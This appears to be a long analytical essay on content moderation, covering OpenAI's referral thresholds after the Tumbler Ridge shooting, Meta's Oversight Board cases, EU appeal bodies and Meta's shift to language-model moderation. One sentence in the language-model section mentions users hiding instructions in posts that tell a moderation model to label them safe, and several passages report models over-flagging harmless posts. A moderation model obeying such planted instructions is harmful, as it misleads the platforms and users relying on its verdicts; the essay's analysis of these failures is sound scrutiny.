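In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirmed that the automated system had detected the account and that people had then considered both a ban and a referral to the police. They "did not identify credible and imminent planning" in what they could see. She doesn't say who made the final decision, which is now in dispute. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes lawsuits alleging that OpenAI's global affairs team, under the political strategist Chris Lehane, rejected recommendations to alert the police.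 OpenAI denies this. If the allegation is true, people responsible for the company's public standing decided a question of safety, which is the weakness the Oversight Board warned Meta about.

Unlike the Argentine poem, this case reached people who could use their own judgment. The software flagged the conversations, reviewers took them seriously, and managers considered them. More staff or a faster queue would not obviously have changed the outcome, because the decision depended on the threshold.

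### What OpenAI changed

Banning the account did not keep the user off ChatGPT. She had a second account, and although OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return, it discovered that account only after the police released her name. A ban can also make a dangerous person harder to watch, since the company loses sight of someone who moves to another account or service.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible. A user might now qualify for referral without mentioning the target, means and timing of an attack. Experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. The company also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of repeat offenders and regular checks of the thresholds its software uses.

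O'Leary wrote the letter 16 days after the attack. OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with these experts "several months" before the letter, so some of the changes may have been in place before the shooting. She doesn't mention any attempt to recheck accounts that reviewers had considered under the old criteria. That would have taken little work, at least for the cases in which staff had seriously discussed a referral, and it would be a sensible routine whenever a company lowers such a threshold.

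OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the current process. Software flags a conversation or account, and trained reviewers assess it in light of the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or refer the case for a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the risk. OpenAI now says it notifies the police when conversations show an imminent and credible risk to others, whereas in 2025 it said only that it "may" refer such cases. Users can appeal against bans. The document gives no figures for how many conversations people review or how many users OpenAI reports.

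In the same month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was "deeply sorry" that the company hadn't alerted the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

### How many people to report

Perhaps OpenAI should have reported the user, though that is easy to conclude after an attack. A reporting threshold also applies to everyone who writes something similar and never hurts anybody, including novelists and people with frightening thoughts they would never act on.

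Suppose reviewers see 10,000 worrying accounts a year, and ten of the users will go on to attack someone. Reporting all 10,000 to the police would mean reporting 9,990 harmless people. A stricter threshold that produced 100 reports, including two of the ten attackers, would spare 9,892 harmless people but miss eight attackers. If a report always prevents the attack, reporting everyone is better only for someone who thinks an attack is more than about 1,240 times as bad as a wrongful report. If the police can stop only half of the attackers reported to them, that figure doubles to about 2,470.

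These numbers are invented. Many people would accept a ratio of 1,240 when the harm is a school shooting, but others would point out that a police visit can end badly, and that people who expect ChatGPT to report them may stop telling it things that would have led it to recommend help. The word "imminent" settles this trade-off implicitly, much as Facebook's instruction to treat people of unclear age as adults did. An employee who thought a lower risk was enough would have had to argue against the threshold itself.

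The courts may now set their own threshold. British Columbia announced a lawsuit in September 2026, when its attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the user's chat history with the province (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). In December, a California judge ordered the conversations made public (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026).

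Days later OpenAI asked the courts to dismiss the lawsuits. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI argued it does not have the duty to warn that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had refused the user's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The refusals may show that the model behaved well, but they also suggest that OpenAI's systems had many chances to notice a pattern. Some of the refusals may have been unrelated to violence, however. A ruling that OpenAI had a duty to warn would give chatbot companies a strong reason to report more users, including many who were never going to hurt anyone.

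## Appeals and outside review

Reviewers and specialists can still make wrong decisions. Platforms recheck some decisions on their own initiative, but correcting a mistake usually depends on the affected person noticing the decision and objecting to it.

On Facebook and Instagram, appeals go to first-line reviewers, who can't apply escalation-only rules. Some appeals get no human review. The Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes a sexual image from an account that posted AI-generated pictures of Indian women. A user reported it, and Meta's system closed the report after 48 hours without anyone looking at it. The user appealed, and the system closed the appeal too. Meta removed the image only after the Board had taken the case.

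People who appeal a removal can at least explain their post, an option Meta added in late 2023 on the Oversight Board's advice. In February 2024, Meta received more than 7 million appeals against removals for hateful conduct, and 80% of the people appealing gave an explanation, according to *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Board's report on its first five years. An explanation could tell a reviewer what is in the carousel images that the reviewer's screen doesn't show.

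Since early 2025, Meta has also offered an alternative to appealing. Someone who breaks a less serious rule for the first time can avoid a strike by doing a short exercise about the rule. Nearly 3 million people started the exercise in three months. The exercise is a milder penalty than a strike, but people whose posts broke no rule may choose it instead of appealing, and then Meta never learns of its mistake.

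### Complaints under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Users can challenge removals, restrictions, account suspensions and refusals to act on a report. Article 20 bars platforms from deciding these complaints by automated means alone and requires qualified staff to supervise the decisions. This wording leaves room for software to recommend every outcome and a person to approve each one in a few seconds. The Act also protects only users in the EU. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that users could often appeal mistaken bans only through more AI.

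Users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems since the Act came into force, and platforms have reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission. The error rate across all decisions may differ, because users are more likely to appeal some decisions than others. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them by mistake, and users appeal 50 of the mistaken removals and 117 of the correct ones. If the platform reverses only the 50 mistakes, its reversal rate is 30%, three times its error rate of 10%. The other 50 mistakenly removed posts stay down because nobody appealed.

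The process also has to be easy to find. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made promises from Meta legally binding and gave the company four months to comply. Users will be able to reach the tool for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of the previous 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026).

### Outside dispute bodies

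Under Article 21, EU users can also take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) reports that there were eleven by September 2026. All are free for users, and the platform pays whether it wins or loses. Their decisions aren't binding, partly because lawmakers feared creating a private court system, but platforms must engage in good faith.

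These bodies mostly hold platforms to their own rules. Appeals Centre Europe, in Dublin, checks whether a decision was consistent with the platform's policies, including any exceptions. It could find that Meta had misapplied its rule on slurs, but a user who thinks the rule itself is unjust would have to challenge it elsewhere.

Appeals Centre Europe received 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026. When it could see the content, it overturned 74% of platforms' decisions, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). The figure for the year to March 2026 was 59%. Scam cases, which the Centre began accepting only in December 2025, probably explain part of the rise. The Centre found violations in 86% of more than 1,000 scam cases, according to Irish Legal News' *Appeals Centre Report shows social media platforms failing to remove fraud*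 (2026). Adding 1,000 such cases to the earlier year's results would have raised the overturn rate to about 66%, so scams may not explain the whole rise.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives a fuller breakdown for the year to March. If a platform doesn't send the disputed content within 30 days, the Centre may decide in the user's favor by default.

| What the user disputed | Decisions made after seeing the content | Share overturned | Default decisions |
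|---|---|---|---|
| A suspended account | Fewer than 150 | 35% | About 5,000 |
| A removed post | Nearly 600 | 52% | About 1,200 |
| A post left up after a report | More than 2,100 | 63% | About 1,100 |
| All disputes | 2,907 | 59% | 7,378 |

The default figure for accounts is the total minus the other two figures. Counting defaults as reversals would raise the overall rate from 59% to 88%. But a default shows only that the platform didn't send the content, and its decision may well have been right.

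Even the 59% figure comes from an unusual set of cases. More than 1,000 of them came from three organisations that campaign against or monitor hate speech, and they presumably picked posts they thought broke the rules.

Platforms can ignore default decisions with little consequence. The Centre requested more than 850 items from Google in the year to September 2026 and received two. In October 2025, YouTube, which Google owns, said the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share users' data (The Sun Malaysia, *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*, 2025). The two have since made a data-sharing agreement, so privacy is now a weaker explanation for sending so few items.

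Users who win on the merits may still not benefit. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report figures from User Rights, a Berlin dispute body that employs two of them. User Rights found 84.4% of platforms' decisions unjustified overall, and 72.1% in the cases where it did a substantive legal review. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok and in fewer than 7% against Meta's platforms.

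Sullivan and colleagues argue that the system now rewards quantity over quality, and they blame some of its problems on the lack of fees. Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec had tested outside review in a laboratory game and found that it made platforms' decisions more accurate. But in that game the reviewer's decisions were binding, and complainants paid a fee that they got back only if they won. The final Act allows a small fee, but users choose which body hears their dispute, so a body that charges loses business to those that don't. Hungary's dispute body dropped its fee of about 10 euros in March 2026.

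The proposal to charge complainants a fee comes from people who run a working group for platforms. Platforms pay the current fees, so the group has an interest in fewer complaints. The argument for a fee has some force, since nearly half of the disputes sent to the Appeals Centre in the year to March were ineligible. But platforms lost most of the cases the Centre reviewed on the merits, so frivolous complaints don't look like the main problem. A fee would also deter someone with one wrongly removed photograph more than it would a campaign group.

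### How the Oversight Board works

The Oversight Board hears far fewer cases, but its ruling on a post binds Meta. Users can normally appeal to the Board only after exhausting Meta's own process, and Meta can also refer cases. The Board picks the ones that raise important issues. It chose the Colombian case described below because the case involved art about police violence and offered a chance to examine one of Meta's automated systems. The Board decides urgent cases within 30 days, and Meta has 60 days to respond to its recommendations.

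Whether the Board selects a case often matters more to the user than how it rules. Once the Board picks a case, Meta's experts review the post again and often reverse Meta's original decision themselves, as they did with the Argentine poem and the Urdu newspaper's report on the Taliban.

### The Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020 a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon based on the national police crest, in which three officers beat a person lying on the ground. Meta removed it 16 months later. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) explains that a reviewer had mistakenly added the image to a Media Matching Service bank, a database that software uses to find and remove copies of banned images. This bank covered content related to criminal organisations. Meta said that two reviewers had to agree before an image entered the bank, so either the safeguard failed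 or two people made the same mistake.

The user appealed and lost, with Meta now citing a different rule, but 210 of the 215 people who appealed removals of the cartoon won. Each successful appeal reversed only that person's removal, and the image stayed in the bank.

The successful appeals triggered Meta's system for spotting such errors, which alerted engineers at around the time Meta removed the Colombian user's post. A month later, when the Board raised the case, Meta still hadn't reviewed the cartoon's entry in the bank. Meta then took the cartoon out of the bank and reversed the remaining removals and the strikes that came with them.

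An automatic response would have been safer than an alert that somebody had to act on. Meta could suspend an entry if six or more of the first ten appeals succeed, until somebody checks it. Suppose reviewers mistakenly restore one in ten copies of an image that does belong in the bank, and make these mistakes independently. The chance of suspending that entry wrongly would be about 1 in 7,000. Under this rule, 205 of the 215 people might never have needed to appeal. For images of child abuse, where a wrong suspension would do much more harm, the software could keep removing copies while a specialist checks the entry.

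Meta has since set up a team to manage the banks and a "spike" detector that looks for harmless images causing many removals. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* also describes early tests of a "hygiene sweep", which uses appeals to find the causes of wrongful removals.

### The drill music video

In January 2022 an Instagram account with fewer than 1,000 followers posted a 21-second clip of a drill track by the London rapper Chinx (OS). Drill is a kind of rap that often describes street violence in the first person. London's Metropolitan Police asked Meta to review every post containing the track, warning that it could lead to retaliation between gangs. Meta's specialists concluded that the lyrics contained a veiled threat and removed the clip, as the Oversight Board's *UK drill music* (2022) recounts. They also removed 52 other posts with the track,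 and automated matching removed another 112.

Users normally couldn't appeal a specialist team's decision, even within Meta, because appeals went to first-line reviewers, who lacked the specialists' information and might wrongly reverse the decision. Without an appeal to Meta, these cases also couldn't reach the Board unless Meta referred them. In this case, Meta mistakenly let the user appeal, and a first-line reviewer restored the clip. Eight days later, after a second request from the police, the specialists removed it again.

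The Board sided with the first-line reviewer, finding too little evidence of a credible threat. Escalation had given the decision to specialists with more information, but they relied on the police for most of the extra information. Over one year, the police had asked social media and streaming companies 286 times to review or remove music, and every request concerned drill.

Meta was right to worry about first-line reviewers overruling specialists. It could have sent the appeals to other specialists, but in 2023 it chose to let users go straight to the Board. According to *Expanding user appeals*, more than 200,000 escalated decisions were eligible for appeal to the Board in August 2024. Meta now also tells users when it has removed a post at a government's request, and which authority asked, unless the law forbids it.

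When Meta removed the track from Chinx (OS)'s own account, the resulting strike put him over the limit, and Meta disabled the account. Six months later, while the Board was still considering the case, an automated process permanently deleted the account.

### What a few cases can correct

Meta's Oversight Board decided fewer than 250 cases in five years. Meta reported about 570,000 wrongful removals a day for late 2025, or roughly 250 every 40 seconds. Individual rulings therefore can't noticeably reduce its error rate.

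The Oversight Board's decisions can't be used to measure the error rate of moderation. Estimating an error rate of 10% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes a random sample of about 3,500 decisions. A random sample of 50, roughly the number the Board decides in a year, would give a margin of about eight points. The Board's cases also aren't random, since most come from people persistent enough to appeal twice.

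A single case can still show that a rule or process is faulty, because the same fault affects everyone in the same position. The Board could see that an entry should not stay in Meta's banks after 210 successful appeals, even without knowing the banks' overall error rate. Taking a case also lets the Board ask Meta how its systems work. In the Colombian case, Meta fully answered 24 of the Board's 26 questions.

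Some rule changes have had measurable effects. The Board persuaded Meta to allow "marg bar Khamenei" as a protest slogan. The phrase can mean "death to" or "down with" Iran's supreme leader. Instagram posts containing it then rose by 29% across the same set of pages, groups and accounts. After Meta loosened its rule on the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", widely viewed posts containing it rose by 19.5%. Events may account for part of either rise, since people post more slogans when protests grow.

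A fix that suits an unusual case may do harm in ordinary ones. Without error rates, Meta's Oversight Board can't tell whether the harmless posts a broader exception restored would outnumber the harmful ones it protected. After a case about abortion posts, the Board asked Meta to publish the data it uses to assess how accurately it enforces its rule on violence and incitement, but Meta hasn't done so.

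### Counting recommendations

According to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), Meta had responded to 326 of the Board's recommendations by the end of 2025. Meta says it has committed to implement, or explore implementing, 80% of them, or about 260. That figure covers promises, so Meta's offer to "explore" letting more reviewers make context-specific decisions counts the same as its agreement to clear the cross-check backlog.

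The Board itself reports that Meta has implemented 75% of more than 300 recommendations. This measure is stricter because the Board's staff ask for proof, but an implemented recommendation may still have changed little. In June 2025, for example, Meta confirmed that it had created the framework the Board had requested for judging Meta's work during elections. The Board welcomed this but had not yet seen the framework in use. Both percentages also give minor wording changes the same weight as major enforcement changes.

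### Account bans

Until recently, Meta's Oversight Board ruled on posts but did not review how Meta disabled accounts. It accepted its first such review in the second half of 2025. In June 2026 it expressed "due process concerns" about how Meta bans people, as Bell (2026) reported in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*. In October the Oversight Board (2026) published a statement from its co-chairs, prompted partly by Meta's handling of the "No Kings" Instagram account, which Meta's automation had wrongly taken down.

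On 2 December, the Oversight Board announced another case, described in *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026). It concerns an Instagram account with a racial slur in its name and a profile picture of twentieth-century Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders. Meta disabled the account, and the Board will examine that decision.

Bans are harder to review than removals because they can rest on several earlier decisions, any of which may have been wrong. The Appeals Centre asks for the last post that counted against an account, and platforms rarely send even that. A reviewer could use that post to judge whether the final strike was fair, but would need the account's whole history to judge the ban. Platforms should keep disabled accounts intact while an appeal is open, as the Board recommended after Meta deleted the rapper's account.

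### Criticisms of the Board

Critics doubt the Board's independence because Meta pays for it. The Board replies that its funding is in an irrevocable trust, that members serve fixed terms and that Meta can't take back funds over a ruling it dislikes. These safeguards protect individual decisions well but are less reassuring over the long run, because the trust covered the Board's work only up to 2027 and the most obvious source of further money is Meta. The Board has still criticised Meta in public, for example over the company's rule changes of January 2025.

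The Board's dependence on Meta for information may matter more. In the Colombian case, the Board and Meta spent a long time verifying how many posts the bank had removed. Meta then barred the Board from publishing the number, saying it didn't accurately reflect the quality of the system. The Board admits it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like".

Critics also complain that it is slow. Chala, in *Algorithms, appeals, and avenues*, notes that the journalist Casey Newton has called its pace glacial. The Colombian ruling came eight months after Meta removed the cartoon, although the user got the post back after about one month. A delay of months is tolerable for fixing a matching bank but much worse for a poem about a march that is days away. The 30-day procedure would also have been too slow for the poem.

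The Oversight Board's narrow remit is harder to defend. Meta can decline to change the rule that led to a wrongful removal, and it can rewrite its rules without asking the Board first. Giving the Board binding power over rules would fix this, but it would also let a small appointed body set speech rules for billions of people, and some of those who object to Meta having that power would object to the Board having it too. A more modest change would be to require Meta to show the Board major rule changes before they take effect and to publish the Board's advice, though Meta could still go ahead with the changes.

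## Handing the reviewers' work to language models

Since 2025, platforms have been giving language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, work that first-line reviewers used to do. The model receives the written policy and a post, and produces a verdict with reasons. The platform's software then acts on the verdict or passes the case to a person. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* calls this "policy-as-prompt", because the policy becomes the model's instructions, or prompt.

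### Reading the policy instead of learning from labels

A conventional classifier learns a policy only through labelled examples, so changing a rule means relabelling examples and retraining the classifier. With a language model, the policy team can edit a sentence in the prompt instead. If Meta wanted to allow slurs in political poems, it could add that exception to the prompt and apply it as soon as it had tested the new wording.

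A model can also take in more of the policy than a reviewer can. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* counts about 26,000 words in Meta's published rules, compared with 9,400 in X's and 3,000 in those of the social network Bluesky. At 250 words a minute, a person would need an hour and three quarters to read Meta's rules once. A model can process them again for every post, and it could look at all eight images of a carousel without using any reviewer's time.

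Some models that work this way are free to download. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a developer's written policy, reasons about how it applies to a post, and returns a label with an explanation. Meta's Llama Guard takes a list of harm categories and labels posts safe or unsafe. A small platform could run either one without first collecting thousands of labelled posts.

In practice, the difference from classifiers is smaller. Meta trains its moderation models on reviewers' past decisions, and such a model may keep applying an old rule after the prompt has changed. At Xiaohongshu, a fine-tuned language model became much less accurate after a policy revision.

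The platform's prompt may also conflict with the model developer's instructions, which usually take priority. For example, Meta's rules allow the sentence "Gays are not normal", but a model whose developer trained it to treat such statements as abuse might still flag the sentence. Users can interfere too, by hiding instructions in a post that tell the model to call the post safe.

### Meta's transition in 2026

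In January 2025, Meta said it had started asking language models for a second opinion on some content before enforcing its rules, according to *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025). By May, it was reporting that models were "operating beyond that of human performance for select policy areas", in a statement quoted by the American public radio station WYSU (2025).

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced systems across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the companies that had supplied reviewers. Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators* reports that Meta employed thousands of contract reviewers and didn't say how many it would cut.

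The announcement included results from early tests. The new systems stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, none of which any review team had caught, and cut user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by more than 80%. They found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta said they worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online. It had previously covered about 80 languages.

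Meta's results are impressive on fraud, impersonation and solicitation, where the main difficulty is working out what is going on. One system recognised an account takeover from a login in a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile, none of which looks suspicious alone. Meta gave no results for slurs, hateful conduct or political threats, where people more often disagree about what the rule should be.

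The Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, responded within days in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and of sparing reviewers the worst material, but warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They asked Meta to publish its test results and allow independent oversight.

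The Financial Times reported on 25 June that language models had already replaced about half of Meta's human review requests that year. Meta planned to cut human review of some types of content by more than 90% by the end of the year. The change would save billions of dollars a year, according to the summary in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Meta disputed that cost was the reason. It said that in tests since March, its models had made 13% fewer errors than people and caught 10% more violations.

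Some coverage exaggerated the plan. The headline of Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) described a cut in staff, but the plan was to cut human reviews of some content. Contractors were already losing work, however. One insider said the models still removed or hid harmless posts, and that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) mentions another internal complaint, that the company had too few measures of the models' performance, which Meta rejected.

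In November, Meta employees told the Guardian about "skeleton teams". *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that some groups had shrunk by half or two-thirds and that the automated tools struggled with nuance, especially outside English. Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, quotes an employee who said it had become much harder to reach anyone who could help with a highly nuanced case. Another tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found they no longer existed. If these accounts are right, Meta has lost some of the people to whom a model or a reviewer could escalate a post.

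Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, a roughly sixfold increase in the monthly rate. The timing fits the employees' complaints, but the group can count only the cases it learns about. Its 2026 figure also includes more than two months before the March announcement.

### What 13% fewer mistakes could mean

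Meta repeated the figures from June in its reply to the Guardian: 13% fewer mistakes than humans, on average, and 10% more violations found. It also said that people could appeal and denied that it enforced its rules according to anyone's politics.

Suppose reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 100 of them by mistake. If Meta's figures refer to numbers of posts, its models would remove 990 real violations instead of 900, and 87 harmless posts instead of 100. Precision would improve modestly, from 90% to about 92%.

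An average can also hide a decline on contested speech. Suppose reviewers make 100 mistakes, 90 on spam and ten on slurs. A model that makes 20% fewer mistakes on spam and 50% more on slurs would make 72 on spam and 15 on slurs, or 87 in all. Meta could report 13% fewer mistakes while its employees reported that moderation of nuanced posts had got worse, and both would be right. Separate figures for each policy and language would show whether this was happening.

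### TikTok's cuts

Elton (2026) reports in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* that TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them with automated detection. In August 2025, the company announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London, and some of those dismissed are fighting back. Moderators in Berlin went on strike the same year.

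Lynda Ouazar, who worked at TikTok for three years, told Elton that moderators protect the public from what the software misses. The 97% figure doesn't measure how much moderators contribute. The other 3% of removals would be about 5.6 million videos a quarter, or 62,000 a day. The figure also leaves out harmless videos that reviewers decided to keep and harmful videos that nobody caught.

### How models compare with people

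*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* tested models on 4,000 Bluesky posts containing text and images. Two of the researchers labelled each post according to Bluesky's policy, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed well, with a kappa of 0.81, but none of the labels came from expert moderators. The hardest test used 1,000 randomly chosen posts, of which only about 27 broke the rules.

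| System, on random posts | Share of flagged posts that broke the rules | Share of violations found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 67% |
| Gemma 4 | 42% | 67% |
| GPT-5.6 | 31% | 58% |
| Llama 4 | 30% | 83% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 16% | 50% |
| Bluesky's own system | 100% | 12% |

All the models in the table had Bluesky's full policy. They found far more violations than Bluesky's own system, which combines software and human moderators. But nearly half of the posts Gemini flagged were harmless, so a platform that acted on all its verdicts would make many mistakes. The exact percentages are uncertain because the sample contained so few violations.

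The differences between models matter because a platform that switches models can change many moderation decisions overnight without editing its policy. The Financial Times reported that Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and had told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark.

Models built for safety work did worse than general ones. Most of the posts Llama Guard 4 flagged were harmless, even with Bluesky's policy in its prompt, and it did worse than Llama 4, the general model Meta made it from. Shieldstral, trained to follow whatever policy it receives, flagged 34% of the random posts. The study didn't include gpt-oss-safeguard, but Shieldstral's result is a reason to test any policy-following model on ordinary posts before relying on it.

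Language models are much cheaper than human moderators. Running all 4,000 posts through Gemini cost $49 at most, or about 1.2 cents a post. A moderator in Nairobi who earned $414 a month and made 468 decisions on each of 21 working days would cost about four cents a decision in wages alone.

When the policy gave models only the names and descriptions of the labels, they flagged far too many posts. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number they flagged, yet about 95% of individual verdicts stayed the same as the amount of detail changed. This is possible because most posts are plainly harmless. If a model flags 8% of posts, halving that changes only 4% of its verdicts. A platform testing a new prompt should therefore check which flagged posts got a different verdict, since the overall share of unchanged verdicts will nearly always be high.

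For the best model, examples worked about as well as rules but cost nearly three times as much. Giving models the past cases most similar to each post made them flag too many posts, although Chen and Zhang had found large gains from a similar method. This is probably because the similar cases all came from posts that Bluesky had acted on. A useful set of precedents would also include similar posts that moderators had left up.

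In *AI vs. Human Moderators*, Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025) compared language models with professional reviewers at judging brand safety, which is whether an advertiser would want to appear beside a video. The videos were in several languages. They concluded that models such as Gemini, GPT and Llama were effective at this task. All four researchers work for Zefr, which has a commercial interest in the subject. Advertisers' preferences are also a different standard from what a platform should allow.

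### Reclaimed slurs

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) directly tested the problem in the Argentine poem. It gave eight AI systems the 300 posts from Chance and colleagues' study of reclaimed slurs, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of the group members who had labelled the posts. Kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the n-word, nearly every system agreed with the majority less often than expected by chance. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, but its developers had designed it mainly for conversations with chatbots.

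About 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only two systems did better, and only after the researchers added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt.

The definitions helped some models and made others worse. ShieldGemma, a Google model, scores how likely a post is to break a policy. When the researchers added a sentence saying that reclaimed language was not a violation, the model's average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. So much of the apparent improvement came from the model becoming more lenient in general.

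When the researchers added the definitions, the models' explanations changed more than their verdicts. Words from the definitions appeared throughout the explanations, and "reclamatory" became one of the most common terms even in explanations of why a use was derogatory. A platform that sends such explanations to users will sound as if it has applied the rule carefully, even if it hasn't.

Chance and Chang tested older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and newer ones may do better. The majority view is also an unreliable standard, because the people who labelled these posts barely agreed with each other. The study is better evidence that a model may not apply an exception added to its prompt than of how current models would judge the poem.

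### Whether models know which posts are contested

Many of these mistakes could be made harmless if the model passed contested posts to people. The simplest way to find those posts is to ask the model how confident it is. Wawer and Chudziak tried this on their 1,000 comments and found that stated confidence was only a weak guide to human disagreement, with a correlation of 0.26. Asking the same model ten times and measuring how often it changed its answer raised the correlation to 0.31. Their panel of five prompted outlooks reached 0.41, the highest of the methods that needed no training on human disagreement.

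Suppose a platform takes one comment from the quarter that people disagreed on most and one from the rest. A model's stated confidence identifies the more disputed comment 61% of the time and the panel identifies it 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The panel costs more because it needs five model calls for each post, and it still misses many disputes.

Platforms may also choose the wrong signal. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) tested a cheap model on 142,658 news-site comments, each with a record of how many people had found it toxic. Breaking the judgment into many small questions and measuring how much the answers conflicted was better than the model's ordinary confidence at finding comments that divided people, but worse at reducing the cost of mistakes. A platform that chooses its escalation method by that cost will therefore tend to choose the one that finds fewer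 disputes. The paper calls the right threshold "a contested value judgment, not an engineering constant".

Alipour and colleagues found that language models matched moderators' final decisions less well on disputed Reddit cases than on undisputed ones. On the disputed cases, the models matched removals more consistently than approvals. Unless a platform corrects for this, its models will probably lean towards taking disputed posts down.

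### Consistency and repeated mistakes

The best argument for replacing reviewers is that it spares people the harm of watching videos of torture. Meta says its new systems will take over repetitive reviews of graphic content, and a model might be worth using there even if it is slightly less accurate than people. The argument is weaker for a queue of political insults, where the psychological benefit is less certain.

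Models are also more consistent than human reviewers, who may decide differently at the end of a shift or disagree with a colleague. Chance and Chang ran each model three times on the same posts and got nearly identical explanations each time. This consistency is valuable if everyone agrees on the right answer.

When people disagree about values, giving everyone the same answer doesn't show that the answer is right. In the earlier example, 60% of reviewers would remove the post, so about four in ten such posts survive a first review by a person. If one model reviews them instead, all of them may survive or none. This is fairer in that similar posts are treated alike, and Facebook in 2018 would have welcomed it. But the answer may come from the model's training, without anyone on the policy team having considered the question.

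A model's mistakes also repeat. Suppose 10,000 harmless posts contain the same unfamiliar phrase. Reviewers who independently misjudge one in ten would remove 1,000 of them, and if the users who posted them all appealed to similar reviewers, 100 posts would stay down. A model that misreads the phrase could remove all 10,000, and an appeal to the same model might restore none. But one correction to the model can fix every case, provided somebody notices the problem.

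Appeals to people are one way to notice a model's mistakes. 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese account of the Financial Times report, says that human reviewers usually handle users' appeals at Meta. EU law bars platforms from deciding complaints by automated means alone. Using several different models would catch other mistakes, but not all of them. Chance and Chang's systems came from several developers, and as a group they did worst on the same word.

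*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* raises a different objection, that a model can't take responsibility for a decision. The paper concludes that models should only assist or supplement human decisions. A platform can partly address the objection by making a named team responsible for each model's mistakes. That team would need enough staff to investigate complaints and the authority to switch the model off.

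### Keeping a human benchmark

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that the company compares each model's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers" and deploys the model only after it has consistently performed better than Meta's current methods. Human judgment therefore remains the standard, even when Meta says that models outperform humans, so a model that shares the experienced reviewers' mistakes will score well.

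This benchmark will get weaker if Meta doesn't maintain it. Experienced reviewers presumably learned by reviewing posts, so a company that sends most posts to models will train few new reviewers. Slang and politics change, so old labels become a poor guide to new posts. If Meta then uses models to label the samples it tests models on, a high score will show only that one model agrees with another.

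A platform could afford to keep enough human reviewers for a good benchmark. Suppose it wants to know the error rate for each of 20 policies in each of 50 languages, every quarter. A margin of about one percentage point takes 3,500 decisions for each rate, or 3.5 million a quarter. If two people judge each post, a third breaks ties, and each review takes 150 seconds, the work would occupy about 760 people. A margin of three points would need only about 85. Either number is far below the thousands of contractors Meta has used, though a platform would have to hire for every language and keep these reviewers independent of the team that builds the models.

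Meta plans to strengthen its own specialist team and says that people will continue to write the policies, train and evaluate the models, and make the "most complex, high-impact decisions". Its two examples are final decisions on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. Both have serious consequences for somebody, which is a sensible reason to keep them for people and one that software can easily apply.

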